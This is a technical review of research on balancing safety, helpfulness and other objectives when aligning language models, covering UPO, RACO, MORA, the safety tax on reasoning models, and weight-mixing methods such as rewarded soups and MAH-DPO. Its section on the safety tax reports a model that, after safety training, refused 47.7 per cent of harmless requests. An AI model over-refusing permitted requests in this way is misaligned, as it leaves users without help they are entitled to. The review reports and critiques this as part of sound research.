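Badrinath and colleagues give a proof that π\* is the optimum of their approach, but the proof uses a different loss from the one they train with. The loss in the proof penalises KL(π_θ‖π_aux), which requires sampling from the policy. In training, they minimise KL(π_aux‖π_θ) instead, because that works with stored responses. The proof also replaces the preference loss with the average preference reward. Each of these has the right optimum when paired with its own KL penalty, but they are not interchangeable once another term is added.

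The earlier example with three responses shows the difference. The unsafe answer A, the partial safe answer B and the refusal C have human preference scores of 2, 1 and 0, and safety scores of 0, 1 and 1. The table uses a safety weight α of 2, a β of 1 and DPO as the preference loss. It also assumes there are enough comparisons to estimate accurately how often people choose each response.

| Policy | A: unsafe | B: partial, safe | C: refusal |
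|---|---|---|---|
| Intended optimum | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Preference loss alone | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| UPO, γ = 0.5 | 34.2% | 39.9% | 25.9% |
| UPO, γ = 2 | 18.3% | 43.9% | 37.8% |
| UPO, γ without limit | 6.3% | 46.8% | 46.8% |

UPO's policy falls between the policy for preferences and the policy for safety. The intended optimum multiplies the two policies, which favours B, the only response that does fairly well on both. None of the UPO settings in the table comes close to this optimum. Raising γ to suppress A also makes refusals more likely, because the likelihood term trains the model to imitate refusals as readily as safe answers. With this many comparisons, MODPO would reach the intended optimum exactly in this example. The case for UPO therefore depends on how it performs on real data, where most pairs have a single label.

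### Five models and two cheap rewards

The experiments used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and the original LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. The training data mixed Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues with OpenAssistant and a set of preferences from Reddit. One auxiliary reward was for readability. It was 1 for text at or below a US fourth-grade reading level, fell to 0 at the ninth-grade level, and stayed at 0 above that. The other came from a public classifier that estimates six kinds of toxicity, including insults, threats and sexually explicit text.

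Fewer than 5 per cent of the training responses were unsafe, but in 22.2 per cent of pairs the chosen response was less safe than the rejected one. Most of these conflicts must have been mild. Each pair has two responses, so fewer than 10 per cent of pairs could have contained an unsafe one, and in more than half of the conflicts both responses counted as safe.

GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses with the dataset's chosen responses on 512 prompts, judging helpfulness, safety and brevity together. To measure safety, Badrinath and colleagues counted how often the toxicity classifier rated the model's response less safe than the chosen one. The table gives averages over the five models.

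| Training | Win rate | Violations, most unsafe tenth of prompts | Violations, all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 29.4% | 36.2% | 2.7% |
| KTO, preferences only | 20.2% | 45.7% | 3.3% |
| Offline PPO, preferences only | 31.7% | 36.6% | 2.5% |
| MODPO | 22.1% | 46.8% | 4.0% |
| UPO | 32.3% | 28.2% | 2.2% |

Offline PPO applies PPO's clipped update to the stored responses, with a fixed reward for chosen and rejected ones. It matched UPO's win rate without any auxiliary reward, though it had more violations.

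KTO and MODPO did worse than the model they started from, mainly because of their results on the Pythia models. KTO won 3.1 per cent of comparisons on the smallest Pythia, compared with 41.8 per cent on the larger LLaMA. Badrinath and colleagues found that KTO and DPO made Pythia's responses rambling. On the largest Pythia, about half of the responses were more than five times as long as the chosen ones. A judge told to penalise unnecessary length will mark these down heavily, so much of UPO's lead in win rate comes from avoiding such long responses.

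UPO cut violations on the most unsafe prompts by 17.5 points relative to KTO, but by 8 points relative to the starting model, because KTO had raised them by 9.5. UPO barely improved readability over the starting model, with an average reward of 0.51 against 0.49, so it mostly prevented a loss that preference training would otherwise have caused.

The weights help explain this. Readability had a weight of 0.05 and safety 0.95, chosen by intuition because toxicity seemed more important. With α/β at 5, the difference between the least and the most readable response changes a response's weight in the loss by a factor of e^0.25, or 1.28. The same difference in safety could change it by a factor of about 116. Readability had a clear effect when it was the only auxiliary reward. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA then wrote at an average grade level of 7.0, compared with 9.2 after KTO, and its win rate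 did not fall.

The first version of the paper found almost no safety gain over the starting model. On the most unsafe 5 per cent of prompts, violations averaged 14.0 per cent with the method and 14.4 per cent for the starting model. As printed, that version's safety reward was the highest of the six category scores, so an abusive response could score well if it contained no threats. This may be a misprint. The final version gives each category its own reward, which is safer either way.

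### What a random reward revealed

The most informative experiment replaced the auxiliary reward with random numbers between 0 and 1. On the larger LLaMA, the win rate was 41.8 per cent with KTO alone, 44.8 per cent with the real rewards and 47.4 per cent with the random ones. These differences are within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the real rewards raised the win rate.

Badrinath and colleagues present this as evidence that UPO can tolerate noisy rewards. They calculate that, with a random reward, γ times the average weight is about 1.2, so the second term amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on all the responses. That fine-tuning keeps the policy close to sensible text. It would also counter a problem that Cherednichenko and Klypa observed with pairwise losses, where even the chosen responses become less likely.

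The same explanation applies to much of the run with real rewards. Since most of the data is safe, most responses to a prompt get nearly the same safety score, so their advantages are close to zero and their weights close to 1. On those prompts, UPO is roughly KTO plus fine-tuning. The report on the random run doesn't include toxicity or readability scores, so we can't tell how much of the improvement over KTO would have occurred without a meaningful reward. I expect fine-tuning alone would bring violations back to about the starting model's level, which would leave the reward responsible for the last 8 points.

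### Other offline methods with the same rewards

The fairest test of a separate term is to compare it with a margin added to the same preference loss. Badrinath and colleagues made this comparison using DPO on the larger LLaMA. The violations reported are again for the most unsafe tenth of prompts.

| Training | Win rate | Violations | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, preferences only | 36.1% | 50.2% | 0.29 |
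| MODPO | 38.8% | 46.8% | 0.29 |
| DPO with the reward written in the prompt | 39.4% | 51.5% | 0.28 |
| UPO with DPO | 45.1% | 27.0% | 0.43 |
| UPO with KTO | 44.4% | 23.8% | 0.51 |
| Offline PPO with auxiliary rewards | 44.1% | 28.0% | 0.47 |

Giving the auxiliary reward its own term in the loss nearly halved the violations, while MODPO's auxiliary margin changed almost nothing. This fits the data, because when both responses are safe, the margin is close to zero and MODPO reduces to DPO. The third method adds each response's auxiliary reward to the prompt during training and requests the maximum reward at test time. It had no visible effect on safety or readability.

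MODPO's poor result depends partly on the set-up. In the first version of the paper, MODPO training diverged on this same model, which wrote only in German and won no comparisons. For the final version, Badrinath and colleagues tuned MODPO's settings, and its win rate rose to 38.8 per cent. They accept that MODPO may have done better in its developers' own experiments because those used training data with many unsafe responses and a reward model fitted to expert labels.

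Offline PPO came much closer to matching UPO. With the same auxiliary rewards, it was within the margin of error of UPO on all three measures when UPO also used DPO. Averaged over the five models and all prompts, its violation rate was 2.4 per cent, against 2.2 for UPO, which is again too small a difference to separate them. So the benefit does not seem specific to UPO's loss. Both methods score each response separately, whereas MODPO uses only the difference between two responses.

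UPO has practical advantages over offline PPO. Its extra calculations took about 0.15 milliseconds per example on the larger LLaMA, while offline PPO's took 0.28 seconds because it runs an additional pass through a language model. Offline PPO also occasionally broke down, often when safety had more weight than readability. Another offline method, DRO-V, had a similar win rate of 43.9 per cent, but its gradients reached about 100,000, compared with about 20 for UPO.

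UPO also responded better to changes in the weights. Badrinath and colleagues trained models, splitting the weight differently between safety and readability, and measured how well each result correlated with its weight. The correlations for safety and readability were 0.48 and 0.75 with UPO, 0.53 and −0.24 with offline PPO, and 0.11 and 0.00 with DRO-V. With a correlation of 0.48, a developer has only loose control over safety. Weighting the two equally raised UPO's win rate but made it less safe.

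Strengthening the whole auxiliary term did not reliably help. In the first version, doubling α/β from 5 to 10 raised violations from 10.5 to 14.8 per cent, though the difference was within the margin of error. Larger exponents concentrate training on a few responses, so going beyond a moderate setting may bring little benefit.

### Where the evidence is thin

The toxicity classifier supplied both the training reward and the safety results. Badrinath and colleagues defend this as the most direct way to check whether a method optimises its objective. They are right, but this check can't show whether the responses are safer by any other standard. Toxicity classifiers also respond mainly to offensive language, so polite instructions for something dangerous could score well. When asked for more ways to abuse a pet gerbil, the UPO model treated the question as a joke and suggested letting the gerbil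 run the household. That response is harmless, but it is little evidence of how the model would handle a serious request.

The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Under the paper's own prompt, UPO with DPO beat plain DPO by 45.1 to 36.1 per cent. Under AlpacaEval's prompt, plain DPO led by 58.1 to 48.9. Badrinath and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers, and found a correlation of 0.90 between average length and win rate. Their own prompt includes an instruction to avoid needless length, which favours UPO's shorter answers.

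All five models were already old in 2024. Badrinath and colleagues avoided newer ones such as Llama 3 because their developers had already trained them for safety, which left less for an auxiliary reward to improve. Developers now start from such models, so their gain could be much smaller. Later offline work has not tested this. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tests MOPO, the constrained method, on models with 1.3 billion parameters.

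Badrinath and colleagues did not compare against reinforcement learning on fresh samples because they considered it too expensive. They estimated that generating 32 responses would take 2.5 minutes on eight A100 processors, so 15,000 training steps would take 26 days. That rate, about 13 responses a minute, is slow enough to suggest that their generation software was the bottleneck. They also argue that a developer could spend the same money on training a larger model offline, and cite a result in which DPO on a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the best sampling method on the 1.4-billion-parameter version by 68.4 to 55.1 per cent. But the larger model would have had an advantage before either method was applied, and a developer who has already chosen a model can't switch to a larger one.

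Fresh samples could help UPO in particular, because its second term, like MODPO's margins, covers only responses already in the dataset.

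## Does the conflict come from the objectives, the prompts or the weight updates?

Training a model on one signal often makes it worse on another, and the right remedy depends on the cause. The weight updates may conflict, with the two signals pushing the same weights in different directions even though some other setting of the weights would satisfy both. In that case, a better update rule should help. Many training prompts may instead allow no response that does well on both signals, in which case developers should change the prompts. The objectives themselves may also be opposed, as brevity and detail often are. No training method can then satisfy both, so the developer has to choose between them.

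### Updates that collide

The gradient of a loss gives how quickly that loss rises as each model parameter increases, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. Two gradients conflict when their inner product is negative, so that a small step against one gradient lowers its loss but raises the other loss.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, work through a case with only two parameters. There are two prompts, each with two possible responses, a and b, and each parameter is the log-odds of choosing a over b on one prompt. Objective 1 favours b on the first prompt and a on the second, while objective 2 favours the reverse. The policy starts undecided on the first prompt and leaning towards b on the second. The gradients of the two DPO losses are

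$$g_1=(1,\,-1.76),\qquad g_2=(-1,\,0.24),\qquad \langle g_1,g_2\rangle=-1.42$$

Suppose objective 1 has a weight of 0.05 and objective 2 a weight of 0.95. The weighted gradient is (−0.90, 0.14), and a step against it lowers objective 2's loss but raises objective 1's. Raising both parameters by the same small amount would lower both losses. Objective 2's loss would fall on the first prompt and rise only a little on the second, while objective 1's loss would fall more on the second prompt than it rose on the first. Some small step always lowers both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero.

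Conflict-averse gradient descent, a method from 2021, looks for such steps. It adds a correction to the weighted gradient, made from a mixture of the separate gradients, and chooses the mixture that most improves whichever objective gains least. In the example, the mixture is 69 per cent objective 1 and 31 per cent objective 2, so the objective with a twentieth of the weight dominates the correction. Chen and colleagues' method, RACO, prevents this by capping each proportion p_i at the weight w_i that the developer chose:

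$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\left(g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i\tilde p_i\,g_i}{\|\sum_i\tilde p_i\,g_i\|}\right),\qquad \tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i)$$

Here g_0 is the weighted gradient, η is the step size, and c, which is between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. The cap, which Chen and colleagues call clipping, cuts the proportions to 0.05 and 0.31. The table gives the results for the example, with the loss for objective 1 first in each pair.

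| Update rule | Losses after 1 step | Weighted loss | Losses after 100 steps | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41, 0.41 | 0.46 | | |
| Weighted gradient | 1.47, 0.37 | 0.42 | 2.87, 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Conflict-averse | 1.39, 0.39 | 0.44 | 1.77, 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Conflict-averse, clipped | 1.51, 0.33 | 0.39 | 2.19, 0.12 | 0.22 |

Only the unclipped rule improves both objectives at the first step. The clipped correction points in almost the same direction as the weighted gradient, so it mainly lengthens the step and worsens objective 1 more than the plain weighted gradient would. With weights this uneven, clipping keeps to the developer's chosen weighting but removes most of the correction's intended benefit. After 100 steps, the plain weighted gradient has nearly reached the lowest weighted loss possible here, about 0.20, and the clipped rule has not.

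RACO's convergence theorem gives the same guarantee as ordinary gradient descent on the weighted loss. Any point RACO converges to has a zero gradient for that loss, which also makes the point Pareto critical, meaning that no small step improves every objective. A neural network has many such points, and RACO might reach a better one than gradient descent would, but the theorem does not show that it will. Chen and colleagues also prove that, with two objectives, the guaranteed progress on the weighted loss at each step is at least as large with clipping as without it. They acknowledge that their proofs assume exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from small batches.

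### Where RACO's gains come from

The summarisation experiment used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries. The two objectives were quality, as judged by people, and conciseness, which favoured the shorter summary in each pair. When the weights were 0.8 and 0.2, a weighted sum of DPO losses and the rival method AMoPO generally improved the objective with the larger weight and worsened the other. RACO improved both on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when quality had the larger weight. Clipping helped most at these uneven weights, unlike in the small example.

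In 60 per cent of the pairs, the better summary was the longer one, so quality and conciseness had opposite winners. Chen and colleagues scored each objective by averaging σ(log π(winner) − log π(loser)) over held-out pairs. When the winners are opposite, the two scores for that pair add up to 1 under any policy. Any rise in the combined score must therefore come from pairs in which the better summary is also the shorter one. RACO seems to learn more from those pairs than the other methods do, but it can't have reconciled the two objectives on the rest.

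To test safety, Chen and colleagues trained four models of about 4 billion parameters on separate comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-5.1 judged the responses and was told to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won between 53.0 and 76.5 per cent of comparisons with the same two methods. With equal weights it won between 47.0 and 71.1 per cent, and with a helpfulness weight of 0.2 one result was as low as 43.4 per cent. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/166, so the test probably had 83 or 166 prompts, and the results near 50 per cent could easily be due to chance.

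The researchers also chose c separately for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, which gave RACO a setting to tune that a weighted sum lacks. Earlier work on multi-task learning gives reason to worry about this extra tuning. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) found that specialised update rules did no better than a well-tuned weighted sum, and warned that poorly tuned baselines can create the illusion of large gains. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) cites another study in which avoiding competition between gradients could lower performance.

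Conflict between gradients is also a poor predictor of results. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients throughout training and found little relation to how well the models performed. On the Pareto front, the gradients of two objectives point in exactly opposite directions unless one is zero, so conflict late in training may only mean that the policy has reached the front.

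Newer work on language models gives more support to the idea that weight updates conflict. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) reports that even a large fixed weight on alignment failed to suppress harmful behaviour consistently during fine-tuning, and proposes an adaptive weight instead. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures the angle between safety and utility gradients for each attention head, so that developers can address the conflict in the parts of the network where it is worst.

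Helpfulness and harmlessness objectives can interfere with each other in the reward model, before anyone trains a policy. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness comparisons, harmlessness comparisons or both. Nearly half of the neurons most active for one aim were also among the most active for the other. Copying the activity of these shared neurons into a model trained on both aims pushed its scores in opposite directions, depending on whether the activity came from a helpfulness model or a harmlessness model.

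Averaged over 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models were only slightly less accurate than the helpfulness-only models, at 50.3 per cent against 51.3 per cent. But on Do Not Answer, a set of requests that a model should decline, the mixed models got right only 33 per cent of the items that at least one specialised model got right. The proportions of the two kinds of training data might explain this just as well as competition for neurons does.

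### Prompts that leave no room

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to the prompts. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt in a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. On the safety prompts, more than 30 per cent of responses got the lowest helpfulness score, 1 out of 5, at every sample size. On the helpfulness prompts, the share scoring 4 or 5 changed by less than 2 percentage points across sample sizes. They conclude that the prompt limits the rewards a response can receive.

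These shares are weak evidence for a ceiling. Drawing more responses from the same model should leave the proportion of poor ones about the same, whether or not an excellent response is possible. The best response to each prompt would be better evidence, but it would still show only what this model tends to write. The judge also had instructions to ignore harm when scoring helpfulness, so the dangerous answer to a dangerous request gets the top score. Part of the ceiling therefore comes from the definition of helpfulness. OpenAI's safe-completion reward, by contrast, gives credit for explaining a refusal and offering alternatives.

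The training results are more persuasive. Huang and colleagues used the sampled responses to build preference pairs and trained on both kinds of prompt together. With 16, 32 and 64 samples, the helpful win rate was 54.4, 53.0 and 54.3 per cent, and harmlessness stayed above 99 per cent. Training for helpfulness alone gave a win rate of 68.3 per cent, so there was room to improve, but extra sampling did not raise the rate.

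Their remedy, MORA, rewrites the prompts:

1. Find safety prompts on which the model's average helpfulness score is below 3.5.
2. Pair each with an unrelated harmless request, and have a language model write four messages that naturally contain both.
3. Sample eight responses to each message, and discard any message whose responses are all safe or all unsafe.
4. Keep the message with the widest gap in reward between its best safe response and its worst unsafe one, and use those two responses as a DPO pair.

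In one example, a user asks how to get a neighbour's legally parked car towed, then asks about the thinking errors covered in cognitive behavioural therapy. The model should decline the first request and answer the second.

In sequential training, which teaches one aim after another, MORA beat the best alternative on a Llama model by 12.4 points in harmlessness, 5.1 in helpfulness and 6.0 in truthfulness. These are the paper's headline gains of 5 to 12.4 per cent. Across all four combinations of model and dataset, its gains over the same method ranged from 0.7 to 21.2 points. In simultaneous training, the paper reports an average score of 86.67, 4.6 points ahead of the next method. However, the two scores behind that average, 96.54 for harmlessness and 79.13 for helpfulness, average 87.84, so one of the printed figures must be wrong.

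Rewriting the prompt doesn't remove the conflict on the original request. In this report's running example, the thorough unsafe answer A would still beat the partial safe answer B on preference, and B would still beat A on safety. The added question only gives the model another way to be helpful while staying safe. This is still useful because a model that sees only dangerous requests in its safety data can learn that safe responses are short and empty, and the combined messages break this false link. But they do little for a developer who needs a better response to the towing question alone.

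The evaluation can't show where the conflict comes from, because it measured harmlessness and helpfulness on different prompts. A model that refused every prompt in the harmlessness test would get a perfect score. The same safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, also labelled the training data and graded the results. Some of the trade-off clearly remained under MORA. Its helpful win rate was 64.4 per cent when safety training came second, compared with 73.2 when safety training came first and 77.2 after training for helpfulness alone. Plain DPO scored 62.4 with safety training second, so nearly all of MORA's advantage over DPO in that order was in safety.

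### Aims that oppose each other

Before training a model, a developer would want to know which objectives, if any, conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026) tested two predictors that take little compute. One is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs on which two objectives prefer different responses. The other is the correlation between the two objectives' scores on the starting model's responses to 400 prompts, with one response per prompt. Tsoi and Dönmez then used MODPO to train models on helpfulness and a second objective, with several weightings of the two. The first five rows use HelpSteer, which people scored, and the last three use UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored.

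| Second objective | Conflict rate | Correlation | Weights at which both improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2.7% | 0.98 | All |
| Coherence | 6.7% | 0.91 | All |
| Complexity | 20.2% | 0.10 | 2 of 5 |
| Longer answers | 22.6% | −0.16 | Only 0.9 on helpfulness |
| Shorter answers | 77.4% | 0.16 | None |
| Instruction-following | 16.4% | 0.88 | None |
| Honesty | 18.1% | 0.85 | None |
| Truthfulness | 19.2% | 0.81 | None |

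The two rows on length are the clearest evidence that the objectives themselves matter. They use the same prompts, responses and training method, but reversing the preferred length raises the conflict rate from 22.6 to 77.4 per cent. When shorter answers were the goal, models went from concise to helpful as the weight on helpfulness increased.

Tsoi and Dönmez conclude that the predictors work on the human scores but fail on the GPT-4 scores, where high correlations led them to expect both scores to improve together. They trace much of the failure to how the models wrote. The UltraFeedback models produced responses of up to about 970 words, and more than 95 per cent of responses repeated a four-word phrase. When they generated new responses with controls on repetition, the average length fell by 59 per cent and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Some of the apparent conflict therefore came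 from long, repetitive responses, although the same reward model graded both versions and may simply penalise repetition.

The failure may have a simpler explanation. With only one response per prompt, a high correlation can mean that some prompts are easier for both objectives, which is little evidence of whether two responses to the same prompt would rank the same way under both. The conflict rate measures that directly, and it alone fits the table fairly well. Both objectives improved at every weight when the rate was below 7 per cent, and at two weights or fewer when it was above 16 per cent. This pattern is worth testing but not yet established, because it comes from eight settings with one training run each, on older 7-billion-parameter models.

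### What safety training costs in reasoning

Safety training can reduce a model's other abilities, a loss researchers call the safety tax or alignment tax. Two teams measured it on models trained to reason at length before answering. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, tried to reduce it by changing the weight updates, while Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, changed the training data. The table gives average accuracy on each team's own set of reasoning and knowledge tests, so the two halves aren't comparable.

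| Model and safety training | Before | After | After, with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 1.5B, GRPO | 45.9% | 44.2% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B, GRPO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B, GRPO | 73.4% | 72.5% | 73.8% |
| s1.1-7B, fine-tuning on DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% |
| s1.1-7B, fine-tuning on STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% |
| s1.1-7B, fine-tuning on R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% |

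Sun and colleagues train on safety and reasoning tasks together. When the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, they remove the part that opposes reasoning:

$$\tilde g_s=g_s-\frac{\min(0,\langle g_s,g_r\rangle)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the two gradients from the earlier example were g_s = (−1, 0.24) and g_r = (1, −1.76), the corrected safety gradient would be (−0.65, −0.37), which is perpendicular to the reasoning gradient. A small enough safety step then doesn't harm reasoning. Unlike RACO, this method always puts reasoning first. To avoid discarding too much of the safety signal, it also favours reasoning examples that conflict least with safety.

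Removing the projection from the 7-billion-parameter run lowered the score on MATH-500 from 93.1 to 90.6 per cent and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 33.7 to 32.5. The projection helps, but Sun and colleagues go too far in saying that it effectively eliminates the tax. Even with the projection, training lowered the LiveCodeBench score from 39.8 to 33.7. The share of harmless requests that the model refused also rose from 4.7 to 47.7 per cent, and was still 22.3 per cent after they added training on harmless requests that look dangerous.

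Xie and colleagues suspected that safety data written by other models differed too much from the target model's writing, so they had the target model rephrase the reasoning and answers in its own words. Training on the rephrased version of DirectRefusal, a set of short, fixed refusals, recovered 30 of the 39 lost points, while the share of safe responses fell only from 99.5 to 96.3 per cent. The prompts and the safety aim stayed the same, so neither can explain the recovery. Most of the loss must have come from how training changed the weights, and it grew as the data differed more from the model's own style.

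The size of the tax also depends on the test. Xie and colleagues allowed 5,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together. Before any safety training, their reasoning model scored 28.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size scored 57.4. A model that runs out of tokens or answers in the wrong format loses marks even on questions it could otherwise answer correctly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation and safety failures, recommends measuring safety and ability together and not assuming that a loss is unavoidable.

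### An experiment to separate the explanations

To distinguish the three explanations, a researcher could first look for a response to each unmodified prompt that scores well on both signals. This would mean sampling many responses from the starting model and, if none scores well on both, asking experts to write one. If the experts also fail, the aims are opposed on that prompt, at least as the two signals measure them.

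The next step would be to train the same model in four ways, with equal effort spent on tuning each:

- a weighted sum on the original prompts;
- the same sum with conflict-averse updates;
- the same sum with MORA's rewritten prompts added;
- the same sum with separate weights for each category of prompt, so that updates for one category cannot disturb another.

Graders who played no part in training would then score every response on both signals.

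| Explanation | Prediction on the original prompts |
|---|---|
| Colliding updates | Conflict-averse updates or separate weights improve both scores where a good response exists |
| Limiting prompts | Adding rewritten prompts improves both scores, and changing the update rule does little |
| Opposed aims | No method improves both scores where the experts failed |

The source of the conflict probably varies from prompt to prompt. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that much of the loss in reasoning is avoidable, but no update rule can resolve a conflict in which one objective favors the longer of two summaries and another favors the shorter. Where the experts fail, the developer has to set a priority, perhaps by making one reward conditional on the other, or train a model that lets users set the reward weights at inference time.

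## Can the balance between the signals be chosen after training?

A developer who trains a model with fixed weights on the signals has to retrain it to change those weights. Some methods let the user set the weights when running the model. These methods can apply the weights to the model's parameters, its output layer or its prompt.

### Averaging specialist models

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model per reward, all from the same pretrained starting point, and then averaged their parameters. If θ_i stands for the parameters of the model trained on reward i, the combined model is

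$$\theta(\lambda)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i,\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_i\lambda_i=1$$

Two rewards need two training runs, after which any λ is available.

It is not obvious that this should work, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. But fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short way, and over short distances averaging parameters does nearly the same thing as averaging predictions. Averaging predictions has a good justification if it is done with log-probabilities. Under a KL penalty, the ideal specialist for reward r_i is proportional to π_ref exp(r_i/β), so

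$$\prod_i \pi_i(y\mid x)^{\lambda_i}\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\,r_i(x,y)/\beta\Big)$$

This mixture is the best policy for the weighted sum. In the earlier example with β = 1, the preference specialist gives the unsafe answer A 66.5 per cent of the time, and a safety specialist gives it 15.5 per cent of the time. An equal mixture gives A and the safe answer B 38.4 per cent of the time each, and the refusal C 23.3 per cent. No mixture of the two gives A less often than the safety specialist does.

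Rame and colleagues state two conditions for their method to trace the Pareto front. The averaged model must score at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the specialists' scores, and no model from the same training procedure may beat it on every reward. They prove that both conditions hold approximately in a simplified case, and otherwise rely on experiments. With LLaMA-7B and two rewards for summaries, they compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums of the rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. Neither method was clearly better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for weighted sums, and on Reddit posts it was 1.176 for averaging and 1.186 for weighted sums.

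Averaging the models' parameters fails when the models don't share a pretrained starting point, and becomes unreliable when their parameters drift far apart. The theory covers only users whose preferences are a weighted sum of the rewards, which excludes someone who rejects every answer below a safety standard. Averaging can also cancel what the individual models learned. In a test of locating objects in images, training on small objects hurt accuracy on large ones, and averaging the models trained on small, medium and large objects only matched the starting model's performance.

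### A separate output head for each reward

In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2025) train all the objectives together but give each its own output layer, a method called multi-action-head DPO (MAH-DPO). A language model turns the text so far into a vector h, and a final matrix, the head, turns h into a score (a logit) for every possible next token. MAH-DPO keeps one shared network and makes a slightly perturbed copy of the head for each objective. Each comparison pair belongs to one objective, and its DPO loss updates only the shared network and that objective's head W_i.

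At use, someone chooses weights w_i that add up to 1, and the model mixes the logits:

$$\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})=\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_i w_i\,W_i^{\top}h\Big)$$

Because the heads are linear, mixing their logits is the same as averaging their weight matrices. MAH-DPO therefore amounts to averaging parameters in the last layer only.

The objectives can be verifiable or subjective, as long as they can be turned into preference pairs. For mathematics, Shen and colleagues paired a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, which gave 5,574 pairs for accuracy. A language-model judge picked out engaging and unengaging explanations, which gave another 7,930 pairs for engagement. For human values, they used between 50,800 and 59,200 pairs each for helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. For tutoring, they used 1,000 pairs per objective from dialogues about Python programming, which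 reward models labelled for accuracy and engagement. The policies had 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Mathematics: accuracy, engagement | Values: helpful, honest, truthful | Tutoring: accuracy, engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1%, 50.1% | 0.580, 0.304, 0.189 | 65.6%, 32.2% |
| DPO on all pairs together | 72.5%, 71.6% | 0.604, 0.306, 0.201 | 70.4%, 44.6% |
| MODPO | 72.8%, 73.7% | 0.618, 0.348, 0.233 | 70.5%, 36.0% |
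| Averaged DPO specialists | 72.6%, 73.5% | 0.613, 0.322, 0.215 | Not tested |
| MAH-DPO, equal weights | 72.5%, 87.3% | 0.639, 0.369, 0.248 | 68.9%, 45.1% |

MAH-DPO did best on all three values, and its explanations of mathematics were much more engaging. It was no more accurate at mathematics than the other methods, and supervised fine-tuning alone had already reached 73.0 per cent accuracy. In tutoring, it was no better overall than DPO trained on the pooled pairs.

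The judge that labelled the engaging explanations also graded the results, so human ratings are an important check. By majority vote, three annotators rated 64 per cent of the starting model's solutions to 100 problems as engaging, compared with 87 per cent of MAH-DPO's. For the same problems, the judge rated 46 and 85 per cent as engaging. The gain is therefore real, but probably smaller than the judge's ratings suggest.

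### How far do the heads turn the dial?

The balance can be changed after training, but not very far. Moving all the weight from the accuracy head to the engagement head changed accuracy from 73.5 to 72.7 per cent and engagement from 86.7 to 88.4 per cent, with standard deviations of up to 1.75 points for these settings. The accuracy head was almost as engaging as the engagement head even though no engagement pair updated the accuracy head's matrix, so most of the learning must have gone into the shared network. Shen and colleagues describe the result as smooth control with limited interference, but these small changes show that the control is limited too.

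On human values, every mixture they tested beat every single head on all three scores, which is a good reason to mix the heads but leaves a user almost nothing to choose between. The objectives mostly agreed here, with a correlation of 0.715 between helpfulness and honesty. For a harder test, the researchers trained on 7,500 pairs where helpfulness and honesty favoured opposite responses. The helpfulness head scored 0.620 for helpfulness and 0.350 for honesty, and the honesty head scored 0.605 and 0.360. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs fell to 0.340 and 0.073. Contradictory labels should roughly cancel and leave a model near its starting scores, so such a large drop below them suggests that something else went wrong in that run.

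A second technique in the paper changes behaviour much more. The policy writes five candidates for the next step of a response, a reward model scores them, and the policy continues from the best. On mathematics, guidance towards accuracy raised the MAH-DPO model's accuracy from 72.5 to 80.0 per cent, with engagement at 85.5 per cent. The results for guidance towards engagement are less convincing, because it lowered engagement from 87.3 to 68.1 per cent under the normal prompt, and the headline score of 90.6 per cent came from a run whose prompt also asked for engaging explanations.

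### Weights written into the prompt

A policy can also read the weights as part of its input. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, call their version MO-ODPO. For each training prompt, the algorithm:

1. draws a set of weights at random and writes them before the prompt, for example "Helpfulness: 0.8, Harmlessness: 0.2";
2. samples two responses from the current policy;
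3. scores both with every reward model and adds the scores using those weights;
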